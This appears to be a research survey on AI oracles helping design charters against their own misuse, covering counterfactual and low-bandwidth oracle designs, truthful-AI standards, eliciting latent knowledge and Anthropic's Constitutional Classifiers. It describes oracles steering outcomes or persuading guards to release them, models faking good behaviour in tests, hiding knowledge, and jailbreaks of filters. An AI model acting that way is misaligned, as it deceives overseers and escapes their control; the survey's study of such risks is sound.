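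The controllers still need to word the question so that it asks what difference the charter itself would make. Suppose charter C has no effect, but cautious controllers, whose risk of a coup is 2%, would adopt it, and reckless controllers, whose risk is 20%, would not. An oracle with no information about which kind they are would correctly forecast a 2% risk if they adopt the charter and 20% if they don't, because their decision reveals which kind they are. The controllers would wrongly conclude that the charter cuts the risk to a tenth. To isolate the charter's effect, they could ask for both forecasts assuming that a coin toss decides whether they adopt it, since the toss would reveal nothing about their character.

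The oracle may also be poor at forecasting coups. Brenner (2026), in *Myth of the AI Oracle*, argues that even the most capable AI will be limited in what it can predict and will not rid intelligence agencies of surprises, partly because of limits in the data. A seizure of power is a good example of such a surprise, because it is rare and its planners try hard to leave no evidence. Controllers could test the oracle on more frequent events, such as leaks of restricted answers, but a good record on leaks would be only weak evidence that it can forecast coups. Controllers who act on a forecast may also change the outcome it predicts, a problem that later oracle designs tried to prevent.

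### A choice between two charters

The controllers could not choose a charter from forecasts alone, even perfect ones. Suppose Charter A lets most qualified people consult the oracle after a quick check, while Charter B requires several rival organizations to approve every question. Charter B makes misuse less likely but also delays or blocks a lot of valuable research. Here "misuse" means a single serious event such as a coup.

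| | Charter A | Charter B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of misuse | 6% | 2% |
| Share of the oracle's benefits lost | 5% | 40% |
| Expected loss if misuse costs 1,000 | 65 | 60 |
| Expected loss if misuse costs 500 | 35 | 50 |

Each lost percentage point of benefit counts as 1, so losing all the benefits would count as 100. The expected loss is the risk of misuse multiplied by its harm, plus the benefits lost. If the harm of misuse counts as 1,000, the expected loss is 0.06 × 1,000 + 5 = 65 under charter A and 0.02 × 1,000 + 40 = 60 under charter B, so B is better. If it counts as 500, the expected losses are 35 and 50, so A is better. The forecasts are the same in both cases, so the choice depends on a judgement of how bad misuse would be, which no further forecast from the oracle can settle.

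The charters are equally good when 0.06M + 5 = 0.02M + 40, where M is the harm from misuse. This gives M = 875, at which point misuse would be almost nine times as bad as losing everything the oracle offers. The controllers do not have to agree on an exact figure, let alone a full set of human values. If one of them puts the harm from a coup at 1,000, another at 5,000 and a third at 20,000, all three should still choose B, because each estimate is above 875.

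Some choices hardly require weighing misuse against benefits. A third charter with a 7% risk of misuse and a 45% loss of benefits would be worse than A and B on both counts, so anyone who dislikes misuse and likes the benefits can reject it. An oracle that only made forecasts could therefore rule out many bad charters.

When the weights give the two charters similar expected losses, small forecasting errors can change which one is better. If misuse is weighted at 1,000 and the true risk under A is 5% instead of 6%, A's expected loss falls to 55, and A beats B. Any forecaster, human or machine, is unlikely to predict coups to within one percentage point. If misuse is weighted at 20,000, the expected losses are 1,205 for A and 440 for B, and B remains much better even if the forecast for A is a point or two too high.

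Adding up expected losses is a value judgement. Some people would accept a higher average loss to avoid any real chance of a catastrophe. The losses also fall on different people. Patients waiting for a treatment lose most under B, while dissidents who would be imprisoned first after a coup have more to fear from A. A controller who hopes to lead the coup would count it as no loss, or as a gain, and would learn from the forecasts that it is three times as likely under A. So it matters whose weights the controllers use, and they should not be the only people who supply them.

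### Who defines misuse and who drafts the charters

The example supports Yudkowsky's point that advice about what to do needs values from somewhere. An oracle that recommended charter B without asking anyone would have supplied its own. The example does not support the stronger claim that the oracle must therefore contain a complete account of human values, because people can supply the few weights that a particular decision needs and change them later. But values also enter in two places before anyone weighs anything.

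One difficulty is defining misuse. Suppose a president postpones an election by six months during an epidemic, and the courts allow it. The oracle cannot forecast seizures of power until someone has decided whether this counts as one. If the oracle decides, it is making political judgements after all. If the people who control the oracle decide, they may define their own conduct as legitimate. They could instead ask about events that anybody can check, such as whether an election takes place on the planned date and whether the loser leaves office. But a ruler who jails his opponents and then wins an election held on the planned date would pass both tests. It would be safer to ask for forecasts under several definitions, including some written by people who distrust the controllers. If one charter has a lower risk than the other under every definition, the controllers don't need to settle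 which definition is right.

The other is the list of charters to compare. The example supplied two, but in practice someone has to think of them. Yudkowsky's reply to Karnofsky uses Google Maps to show how a search can miss the best option. Google Maps does not examine every possible route, because there are too many, and a faster search method may return a route that is good but not the best. He made the same point with the Rubik's Cube. It took about thirty years to show that some positions need at least 20 moves and to find a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer, and when he wrote, nobody could compute the shortest solution for every position. There are far more possible charters than anybody could compare, and their quality is much harder to measure. An oracle that drafted them would propose whatever its search method could easily produce, and the controllers could not choose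 a better charter that they never saw.

A thorough search has its own danger, because an oracle looking for the charter with the lowest expected loss will favour charters that sacrifice anything the calculation leaves out. The charter that has the security service read private mail might score very well, because the formula doesn't include privacy. Yudkowsky had warned in 2008 that strong optimization for only some human values need not produce a good result overall. People who draft charters themselves search far fewer possibilities and may miss the best one, but their common sense removes most of the monstrous ones before the oracle sees them.

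The controllers should probably do some of each. They could write several charters themselves, invite others from people outside the group, and let the oracle add a few. Besides asking the oracle about the risk of misuse, they could ask, "Which effects of this charter would the people it binds object to most?" This is still a question of fact, because it asks what those people would object to, not whether they would be right. The question gives the oracle a reason to mention the private mail. The controllers should also ask those people directly, since they may object to something the oracle and the controllers both overlooked.

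## Designs for truthful answers that match what the asker meant, 2017 to 2021

An AI's forecast can change the outcome it predicts. People who ask for a share price a week ahead will trade on the answer, and their trading may make it wrong. A respected AI may also cause a bankruptcy by predicting it, because the prediction frightens off investors. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses these examples to show that an AI built only to answer questions can still have an incentive to influence the people who read its answers.

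### Why a reward for accuracy can lead to steering

Suppose a government asks its oracle how likely a coup is this year. If the oracle answers 5%, the army stays calm and the risk is 5%, but if it answers 98%, every faction arms itself and the risk is 98%. Both answers are accurate, but they can earn different rewards. A common scoring rule penalizes the squared error, counting a coup as 1 and no coup as 0. The average penalty is then 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 for the 5% forecast and 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196 for the 98% forecast. Even if the oracle doesn't want a coup for its own sake, it scores better by making one nearly certain, because a nearly certain event is easier to predict.

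Everitt and colleagues drew such situations as diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. For an ordinary question-answering AI, one arrow runs from the answer to the state of the world, because people read the answer and act on it. Another runs from the state of the world to the reward, because the reward depends on whether the answer matches what happens. They proved that an AI can have an incentive to influence something only if a chain of arrows leads from that thing to the reward. The state of the world meets this condition, and the AI can influence it through its answer.

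The proof shows that the incentive is possible but doesn't show that it is strong. People who read a forecast of tomorrow's sunrise can't change the sunrise. Forecasts about coups, leaks and charters are much more exposed to it, because the people whose actions they predict may read them.

The oracle would not work if either arrow were cut permanently. Its answers would be useless if they never reached anyone, and it would have no incentive to be right if its reward never depended on events. The solution that Everitt and colleagues examined instead cuts one arrow at a time.

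### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed that solution in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. As a worst case, they assumed that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that it would earn the highest possible reward by escaping its makers' control, and that at least one of its possible answers would persuade people to release it. An ordinary oracle in that position would give that answer.

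Their counterfactual oracle works like this:

1. The askers choose a quantity F that someone can measure later, such as a company's profit next quarter.
2. The oracle gives its answer, o.
3. With a small probability ε, the system hides the answer from everyone. An automatic scorer waits until F is known, compares it with o and pays the reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure.
4. In all other cases, the system gives the oracle a reward of zero and shuts it down. Only then do people read the answer.

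The oracle's expected reward is therefore

ε × (average score of o when nobody reads it) + (1 − ε) × 0.

No one reads the answer in the first term, so it can influence readers only in the second, where the reward is zero. An answer that persuaded a guard to release the oracle would earn nothing, because the episode ends before the guard sees it.

With the squared-error rule, the average score in an erasure is −(o − m)² − v, where m and v are the mean and variance of F when nobody reads the answer. Neither m nor v depends on o, so the oracle does best by answering m. A small ε doesn't change this, because multiplying every score by 0.01, for example, leaves the best answer the same. The rule also avoids the difficulty Armstrong had in defining accuracy in 2012, at least for quantities that someone can measure.

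The oracle must not be able to predict whether people will read its answer. If it could, it would in most cases predict a reward of zero for every answer and have no incentive to give the true one.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on a small neural network that had to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody saw a prediction, each company made a fixed profit. When people did see it, the company made 70% of that fixed profit plus 60% of the profit the network predicted. For example, if a company's fixed profit was 6 and people saw a prediction of 6, it made 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8.

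An oracle rewarded for accuracy when its answers are public would answer 10.5 for this company, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The forecast would be exactly right, but it would also have raised the profit by 75%. The counterfactual oracle learned to answer 6. Its error fell to zero when its answers were hidden but not when they were public, because it was predicting what would have happened if nobody had seen its answer.

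A forecast of what would happen without a warning is often useful. If a minister reads that the risk of a coup is 20% if she gets no warning, she can replace the palace guard. But she won't be able to check the forecast afterwards, because acting on it changes the conditions it assumed.

### Objections to the design

Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid the askers to consult another oracle after an erasure, even though they will still want an answer. An oracle that expects them to try again will predict a world in which they have read the second oracle's answer, and the problem of influence returns. A commenter on *Oracle paper*, Armstrong's post announcing the work, suggested having the oracle assume that nobody would read any future answers either. Armstrong replied that if the askers try n times, this describes a world with probability εⁿ in which they are very frustrated, and that it would be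 better to make erasures rarer. With ε at 1%, three erasures in a row happen once in a million attempts, and the askers' behaviour afterwards is a poor guide to how they normally behave.

Another commenter objected that the oracle could give a manipulative answer every time and wait for someone to read one. Armstrong answered that the reward covers a single episode, so the oracle has no incentive to influence what happens later. When the commenter asked whether this just assumed the AI would behave well, Armstrong said that the oracle's makers set its reward and can, in theory, limit it to one episode.

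Designers can define the reward, but training may not produce an oracle that cares only about it. In *Returning to ARC*, an August 2026 post, Paul Christiano warned that a sufficiently capable AI could drift into ambitious long-term goals during training. If it wanted people to deploy it as widely as possible, it would do whatever it took to look well behaved in every test, and further training would make it smarter without correcting its goals. Such an oracle might accept a reward of zero today in exchange for its release next year. The counterfactual design is safe for an oracle with the goal its makers intended. Because its safety depends on that goal, the objection is hard to answer within the design.

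### A charter that nobody read

If the controllers ask a counterfactual oracle to write the best charter for governing its use, nobody sees the charter in an erasure, so nobody follows it and the scorer has no results to measure. Armstrong and O'Rourke make the same point about medicine, where asking whether a treatment will work produces a useful answer only if people test the treatment when an erasure occurs. Doctors can test a treatment without seeing the oracle's forecast, but they can't test one that exists only in the hidden answer. The scorer could test a hidden charter on simulated askers, but the oracle would then learn what works in the simulation.

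Forecasts about human-written charters are a better fit. The controllers could write three charters and ask how many leaks each would allow in three months. If an erasure occurs, they pick one charter at random and run it for three months, and the scorer grades the forecast for that charter. Since any of the three might be picked, the oracle does best by forecasting all of them accurately. If no erasure occurs, the controllers read the forecasts and choose a charter. The drawback is that they must occasionally live under a randomly picked charter for three months, so all three have to be tolerable.

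This arrangement has an important flaw when it comes to misuse. The scorer must take its figures from a source fixed in advance, and those figures omit leaks that nobody discovers. The oracle therefore learns to forecast only discovered leaks. If a charter abolished inspections, the oracle would forecast very few leaks, and the figures would probably match the forecast even if many leaks went undiscovered.

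### A choice from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, picks its answer from a list that people draw up. The list contains nothing likely to lead to the oracle's release, and in the extreme case it contains only yes and no. Everyone may read the answer, and the oracle receives its reward once the results are known. As with the counterfactual oracle, the reward covers one short episode, because a series of harmless answers could add up to a dangerous message.

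With eight charters on the list, the oracle's choice carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits. In the terms Yudkowsky used for the Last Judge, the oracle has as much influence as someone who makes three yes-or-no decisions. At worst, it can recommend the worst charter on the list. It can't recommend one better than the best on the list, so people still have to do the hard work of inventing a good charter.

The choice is hard to score because the controllers will never see how the seven rejected charters would have turned out. Armstrong and O'Rourke discuss a similar case in which the oracle picks the most promising research project from a list. They suggest funding its choice along with another project picked at random, and rewarding the oracle for how much better its own choice does. What counts as "better" may be entirely subjective. Controllers could similarly divide their askers into two groups, one under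 the recommended charter and one under a random charter from the list.

They would learn about leaks, delays and complaints from a three-month comparison, but very little about coups. If serious misuse has a 1% chance of happening in a year, it will happen in about one three-month trial in 400. The oracle's reward would depend almost entirely on the minor results, so the oracle would recommend a charter that does well on those.

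A ten-year trial would catch more, but it would delay the next question. Armstrong and O'Rourke explain why with an example of two oracles, each limited to five bits, the longest message people are sure is safe. If people need ten bits, they might ask each oracle for half of the answer. But if nobody can check the first half until the second arrives, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message, and both would be rewarded when it worked. The remedy is to judge and reward each answer before asking the next question. Controllers who choose among eight charters, and then among eight amended versions of the winner, have 64 possibilities, but they will need twenty years if each choice takes ten years to judge.

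The low-bandwidth oracle can also still fulfil its own forecasts, because people read its answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke advise asking only questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not the oracle gives it. They consider the worst questions to be those where naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely. "Which of these charters will the controllers still be obeying in five years?" is close to being such a question. People keep rules partly because they expect others to keep them, so announcing that charter 4 will last may make it last. This would be welcome if charter 4 is good, but the oracle would earn the same reward for picking a bad charter.

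### Protection from the oracle and from its askers

Both designs protect askers from the oracle, but neither was meant to protect other people from the askers. A general planning a coup could give a low-bandwidth oracle a list of eight regiments and ask which is most likely to join him. The answer takes only three bits, and the oracle has no motive to mislead him. He might even prefer these designs to an ordinary oracle, because he can trust the answer.

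The narrow channel makes some thefts slower. Genetic sequences are written in four letters, so each letter carries two bits, and a sequence of 10,000 letters takes 20,000 bits. At three bits per answer, a thief would need more than 6,600 questions to extract the sequence, and a charter with a daily limit would make this tedious and easy to notice. A counterfactual oracle offers no such protection, since it can answer many questions at once and at any length. With either design, the controllers set the limits and can lift them.

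The designs also give up most of the oracle's usefulness. They suit questions with measurable answers or a short list of options, but people who want advice about safeguards usually want to discuss it, ask why, and hear about options they had not considered. For that, they need an AI whose ordinary statements they can believe.

### Standards for truthful statements

*Truthful AI*, the 2021 proposal that supplied the definitions of truthful and honest systems, approached this through rules and institutions. Evans and colleagues proposed a standard that forbids negligent falsehoods, meaning statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI at the time could feasibly have recognised as such. The standard applies regardless of why the AI made the statement, so enforcers don't have to find out what it intended.

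One kind of institution would certify systems before release, and another would judge complaints about particular statements afterwards. Both would have to deal with questions on which informed people disagree, such as Evans and colleagues' example of how minimum wages affect employment. They would let an AI take almost any position if it admits its doubts, and penalize it for overconfidence. Even a precise probability can be overconfident if the AI suggests that no further evidence could change it. Under this standard, an oracle could not tell its controllers that charter A's risk of a coup is exactly 6% and that they need not investigate further, but it could say that the risk seems to be about 6% and that the evidence is thin.

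Statements can also mislead without being false. To detect this, Evans and colleagues propose "truthfulness amplification", in which the user asks the AI about its own earlier statements. She could ask whether she would significantly change her mind after researching the topic herself for a day. She could also ask whether a firm of independent auditors, with a public record of past verdicts, would call the last few minutes of conversation misleading.

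This is a good answer to the problem of effects that nobody asked about, as with the charter that has the security service read private mail. The controllers can ask, "Would we reject this charter if we studied it for a month?" A truthful oracle that knows about the mail, and knows they would reject the charter because of it, has to say yes or decline to answer. If it declines, they have a reason to look harder. The controllers can therefore find out that the charter has a problem without first guessing what the problem is.

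Follow-up questions can also catch honest mistakes. If an oracle is wrong one time in ten and its errors are independent, three answers that support one another will all be wrong only one time in a thousand. Evans and colleagues say that the errors must be at least somewhat independent. That condition is hard to meet for charters, because an oracle that misunderstands how officers behave in a crisis will give consistent answers about coups that are all wrong for the same reason.

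Evans and colleagues expected truthfulness standards to hinder some kinds of misuse. A swindler can't make a truthful AI lie to his victims, and they can question it. If he uses an uncertified AI instead, the lack of a certificate is a warning. These protections depend on the victim being in the conversation, so they wouldn't stop a general from using a truthful AI to plan arrests. The people he means to arrest never speak to it, and his plan doesn't require it to say anything false.

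Their main worry about their own proposal was that whoever decides what counts as true could use that power for propaganda or censorship. An oracle's controllers would have an obvious motive to do so. If they appoint the judges, the oracle may be forbidden to contradict a statement such as "this charter protects the public".

The proposal goes furthest in an appendix on alignment, which here means getting an AI to pursue the goals of the person it works for. Evans and colleagues suggest that people could get the benefit of an aligned AI by asking a truthful oracle the right question. They might ask which action they would most prefer if they could see the result and think about it for a long time in good conditions, or which action would best satisfy their preferences, including their wish to stay in control. This is a more careful form of Bostrom's 2005 suggestion, and people could easily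 ask the same questions about a charter instead of an action.

Evans and colleagues admit that these questions are vague and that an AI might be unable to answer them. In their more modest alternative, the AI predicts the consequences of each option and shares everything relevant it knows, and people make the judgment. But this requires an AI that is candid as well as truthful, and a way to train it to report things its trainers can't check.

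### Getting an AI to report what it knows

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) made this its central problem in 2021. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) starts with an AI that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner that looks for actions leading to good pictures. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras, so that the pictures look fine whatever is really happening. The AI that made the prediction in some sense contains information about the tampering, and the problem is to train it to report that information to people.

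Suppose cameras watch the room where the controllers question their oracle. Trainers show the AI thousands of recordings in which they know what happened and reward it for correctly answering questions such as "Did anyone enter alone?" Two policies that Christiano had already distinguished both earn full reward: reporting what the AI knows, which ARC calls the direct translator, and saying what a human would say, which ARC calls the human simulator. Their answers differ only when the recording deceives people. If an intruder has replayed last night's footage, for example, the direct translator reports the intruder, while the human simulator reports an empty room.

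Carefully labeling the training examples does not solve this. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains that even an error-free list of answers gives the AI no reason to prefer the truth to what the questioner thinks is true. In the post's example, a questioner asks for a superintelligent insight and is delighted to hear that all problems are the fault of the group he dislikes. If a minister asked such an AI who was likely to misuse it, it would presumably name her opponents.

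The Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for solutions, and *ELK prize results* shows how proposals tended to fail. One idea was to reward an AI whose answers vary more with its internal state, on the theory that a human simulator ignores most of what the AI knows. ARC's counterexample is an AI that lists the events that would fit the recording, uses its internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one, and reports it. Its answers vary more with its internal state but are no closer to the truth.

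Researchers have since made progress on easier versions of the problem. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained language models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. One model, for example, wrote replies suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. The researchers then tested techniques to help another AI, acting as auditor, guess the secret. The techniques that worked best in every setting were among the simplest ones, in which the auditor wrote the opening words of a reply and the model revealed the secret as it completed the sentence.

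*MechELK* (2026) describes a method that locates knowledge in a model's internal activity, checks that this knowledge affects the model's behaviour, and elicits it. The paper reports that the method identified the hidden knowledge in 78.3% of the cases where the model's answer was wrong or evasive. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona within the model to report what the main one leaves out. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a model under evaluators of varying quality and tells it which kind it faces, in the hope that it will later behave as it would for an ideal evaluator.

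These results suggest that language models often have knowledge they don't express and that people can recover some of it. An experimenter who has planted a secret can check whether the auditor found it, but controllers who ask an oracle how their charter will fail have no known answer to check against. With a recovery rate of about 78%, they couldn't tell whether the most important weakness was in the missing 22%.

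ARC now aims to explain step by step why a trained network behaves as it does, and then to predict how it will behave in new situations. Such an explanation could show, for example, that a model tells the truth only when it believes it is being trained. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano, the group's executive director, gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He thought that if the approach fails, ARC has a good chance of finding out within six to twelve months. Other researchers would rather avoid the problem by training an AI without any reward for the consequences of its answers.

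### Serving the asker and preventing misuse

A complete solution would make misuse easier, because the direct translator reports whatever the AI knows to whoever asks. The general who wants to know which regiments will join him would get the AI's real estimate instead of his own prejudices. An oracle that better understands what its askers mean also lets them misuse it with less knowledge, because it will answer the question a better-informed plotter would have asked.

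Evans and colleagues note that an AI could be aligned with someone who wants to deceive other people. Their questions about what the asker would prefer after long thought have the same weakness. A decent minister who asks which charter she would choose after years of reflection may get an excellent one, but a ruler who would still want to stay in power after that reflection will get one that keeps him there.

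A controller who wants weak safeguards can also ask the oracle to "write rules that will satisfy the inspectors and still let me approve my own questions." The intended answer is a charter with a well-hidden gap, and the oracle can supply it without saying anything false. Its makers could train it to refuse such requests, but most will sound more reasonable than this one. A hospital director whose patients are dying and an officer who is planning a coup could both ask, in the same words, for a charter with quick checks and few delays, and the same charter might satisfy both.

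An oracle that refuses the officer is no longer just serving its asker's intent. It is judging which intentions deserve help, and that judgement has to come from someone other than the asker, such as its makers, a legislature or the people the charter would bind. The controllers could ask on those people's behalf, "Which charter would the people bound by it choose after long thought?" This is a better question than asking what the controllers themselves would choose, but the officer will not ask it unless someone makes him.

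Sharing control helps somewhat. If five rivals must agree on the wording of every question, none of them can openly ask for a gap in the safeguards for himself. Technical controls also depend on who operates them. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a method, published in July 2026, that confines knowledge with both harmless and dangerous uses to separate modules of a language model, which people can switch on or off. With the biology module off, someone who stole a password would not get a recipe for a pathogen, but the controllers could switch the module back on whenever they liked.

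## Experiments in which AI systems designed rules and safeguards, 2022 to 2026

Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which an AI proposes safeguards against misuse of its own answers and people then try to get around them. The closest work is theoretical. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025), for example, applies lessons from administrative law and considers how delegating governance to AI systems might cause severe harm and reduce human participation in governance. Researchers have tested parts of the task, though, by having AI systems design rules for sharing money, write statements for divided groups, generate training data for filters, and invent ways to correct other AI systems.

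An oracle's charter would have to restrain controllers who may want to break it and have the power to repeal it. How much we can learn about this from an experiment depends on who set the AI's goal, who judged the result, whether anyone tried to defeat the rules, and whether the people restrained by the rules could refuse them.

### A rule that players voted for

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues trained a neural network at the AI company DeepMind to design a rule for sharing money. Groups of four people played an online investment game for real payments. In each round, every player received some coins and privately chose how many to put into a common fund. The game multiplied the fund by 1.6, and a rule divided it among the players. One player always received ten coins a round, and the other three each received the same amount,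 between two and ten.

Suppose the rich player has ten coins and pays in five. The others have four each. Two of them pay in two coins, and the last pays in nothing. The fund grows from 9 coins to 14.4, and three standard rules would divide it like this:

| Rule | Rich player, who paid in 5 | Each poorer player who paid in 2 | Player who paid in nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
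| In proportion to coins paid in | 8 | 3.2 | 0 |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's own coins paid in | 4.8 | 4.8 | 0 |

Splitting the shared fund equally rewards players who contribute nothing, and under that rule people contributed less and less as the game went on. Paying players in proportion to the number of coins they contribute keeps the rich player rich. Paying them in proportion to the fraction of their own coins they contribute treats rich and poor alike, but gives the rich player less reason to contribute.

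The researchers recorded human players and trained neural networks to imitate how they played and voted. The designing network tested rules on these simulated players and learned which rules won the most votes. New human players then played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a standard one, and voted on which to use for the last few rounds. The AI's rule won 66.2% of 776 votes against equal shares, 60.8% of 740 against payment by coins, and 54.5% of 1,744 against payment by fraction. In the most unequal groups, its share against payment by fraction fell to 47.4%, too close to half to show a preference.

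The winning rule was similar to payment by fraction, but it returned almost nothing to players who put in less than about half their coins. Koster and colleagues also trained 61 former players for about an hour to divide the fund themselves and paid them £2 for each vote they won. Of 244 new players, 63.3% preferred the AI to these human designers.

Koster and colleagues also trained a second network on simulated players who cared only about their own winnings. It learned to pay nearly everything to the three poorer players, which looks like a good way to win a majority. But the rich player soon stopped paying in, and everyone ended up with less. Of 736 people in this experiment, 57.2% preferred the rule based on imitations of real players. An oracle that misjudged how controllers behave could make a similar mistake, for example by proposing a charter so hard on the most powerful controller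 that he abandons it. The researchers had about 4,000 records of earlier games to learn from, but nobody has comparable records for people who control an oracle.

The players had a real vote, but only between two rules. They could not reject both or take the fund for themselves. Some tried to profit by paying in little, though nobody was assigned to find a loophole. Koster and colleagues warn that a method based on majority votes could favour a majority at the expense of a minority, and they say their results do not support "AI government". With an oracle, the people most at risk might have no vote, and five controllers could unanimously prefer a charter that lets them exploit everyone else.

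### Statements that a divided group could accept

Controllers have to agree on a charter's wording before they can adopt it. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, trained an AI to help groups with a similar task. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whose theory of communication inspired it. Participants wrote their opinions on a social or political issue, and the AI drafted a group statement, then revised it after they criticised it. The researchers trained the AI to maximise the group's approval ratings.

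The study's 5,734 participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were less divided after AI mediation, but not after simply sharing opinions. The later essay *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* notes that relatively little empirical work had evaluated such tools.

This is encouraging for five rivals who have to agree on a text. But the statements were not binding, so participants gave up nothing by approving one. A minister who endorses "access to the oracle should be fair and accountable" may object once the draft says that a judge can read her questions. An AI that aims for approval also has some reason to leave out such a clause, even if the charter won't work without it.

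### Language models that design or test institutions

More recent studies use language models, which can propose a rule in words without special training for each game. In *LLM Economist* (2025), one language model set taxes for a simulated population of up to 100 people, each played by a language model given a description of that person. Its taxes were close to those a standard economic method would produce. The simulated voters reproduced some political behaviour that nobody had programmed in, including a majority exploiting the rest. *LLM Economist* warns that people could misuse the system to write policies that favour select groups, and a controller could use it to write a charter with a hidden advantage for himself.

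*Large Language Models for Designing Participatory Budgeting Rules* (2026) concerns votes in which residents decide how to spend part of a public budget. A language model wrote rules for choosing which projects to fund based on the votes, and the rules scored well on measures of usefulness and fairness when the researchers applied them to real cases. The residents in those cases had presumably voted under other rules, so they could not have changed their votes to exploit the new ones. A charter's rules would apply to people who had read them and could adapt.

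*Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (2025) describes what it calls a "fairly bare-bone" approach in which one model changes the rules while other models play. The model can add instructions for all the players and change how many rounds of discussion they have. It can also read the text each player is working from. An officer planning a coup would not give an oracle that kind of access.

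*Artificial Institutions* (2026) reports that changing rules, such as who communicates with whom or in what order agents act, can change what a group of language models does even when their preferences and payoffs stay the same. Controllers might therefore hope to test charters on simulated people before living under them, but the simulation might not predict what real people do.

*LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) compared language models with people in auctions. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so it is best to bid exactly what the item is worth to you. People in laboratory experiments tend to bid too much, while most of the language models bid too little. However, large models that did not use extended reasoning often matched the human evidence on how auction formats compare, such as which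 format is harder to play well.

An equally good simulation of charters would correctly rank charter B as safer than charter A but get the size of the risks wrong. As the earlier comparison showed, an error of one percentage point in A's risk can change which charter is better, even though B remains safer. Researchers could also check the simulated bidders against years of laboratory auctions, but they have no comparable record of attempts to seize an oracle.

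### Filters that a model helps to build

The nearest thing to Bostrom's suggestion already in use is a filter that a language model helps to build against misuse of language models. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic made one to keep its models from helping people build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons:

1. Staff write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Explaining the properties of household chemicals is allowed, for example, and explaining how to acquire restricted ones is not.
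2. A language model writes many questions and answers of each kind, and the researchers vary them through translation, paraphrase and known tricks for getting past safeguards.
3. The researchers use these examples to train two smaller programs. One checks each question, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway.

The model did a lot of work here, but people decided what the filter should block. An oracle asked for a charter would also have to identify dangers its controllers had not thought of.

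To build the filter, the researchers also needed a model to write the kind of answers the filter is supposed to stop. They used a version without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. An oracle's controllers would need to guard such a model and its output as carefully as the oracle. Sharma and colleagues left some details of their method out of the paper to keep the system secure.

Anthropic invited 405 people to try to defeat the filter and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a way of asking that gets past the safeguards on nearly all forbidden questions in a field. It counted 183 active participants, who spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on the prototype. None got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. One reported jailbreak seemed to succeed, but the cause was a software error that kept sending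 text for a moment after the filter had flagged it. A charter with sound rules could also fail if the rules were applied too late.

The prototype refused too many ordinary requests, so the researchers built a better version. In automated tests, it blocked over 95% of attempts to get past the safeguards, while the same model without it blocked 14%. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary queries and used 23.7% more computing power. Anthropic also let the public attack a demonstration version, which The Decoder reported would be open from February 3 to 10, 2025. Anthropic later acknowledged that a participant in a bounty programme had found one universal jailbreak against the first generation of filters.

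Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the successor. A very cheap program first checks the model's internal activity for signs of harmful content. It passes about 5.5% of conversations to a stronger filter that reads each answer together with its question. Cunningham and colleagues also retested their own version of the older system:

| | Older system, retested | 2026 system |
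|---|---|---|
| Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attempts | 0.019 | 0.005 |
| Ordinary queries refused | 0.073% | 0.05% |
| Computing cost, older system = 100 | 100 | 3.5 |

Anthropic announced that the new system cut refusals by 87%, comparing its rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the original paper. Compared with the retested system, the cut is about a third. The cost saving is much clearer, since the new filter adds only about 1% to the cost of running the model.

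The evidence that the new system gives better protection is weaker than the table suggests. Testers spent over 1,700 hours on it and found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. At the older system's rate, the expected number was about 3.7. If weaknesses turned up independently at that rate, testers would still find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The testers found no universal jailbreak. Bounty participants also found none that fully defeated an intermediate version, but experts outside the bounty programme found one, with substantial effort and automated tools. A charter that withstands one group of testers may therefore still fail against a better equipped group.

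People have tried much harder to defeat these filters than the rules for sharing money or the group statements. The filters recognise kinds of content, unlike proposed guardrails that would forecast the harm from each answer. They restrain outsiders and ordinary users, who can't switch them off. Anthropic writes the constitution and sets how suspicious a conversation must look before the filter stops it. None of the tests covered what would happen if the company itself wanted a forbidden answer.

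### AI systems that repair other AI systems

A safeguard can also be designed to correct the AI's own behaviour. In March 2026, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) reported that an automated agent could reduce several safety failures in language models, including political bias. A larger study in August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to search for better training methods for smaller models.

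The study covered ten failures. Four concern truth: agreeing with a user's false belief, lying under pressure, making claims that a source does not support, and hiding uncertainty. Three others are seeking power, showing social bias, and scoring well on a task without doing what the user wanted. The remaining three are closer to misuse by people: revealing private information, obeying instructions hidden in a document, and answering disguised harmful requests.

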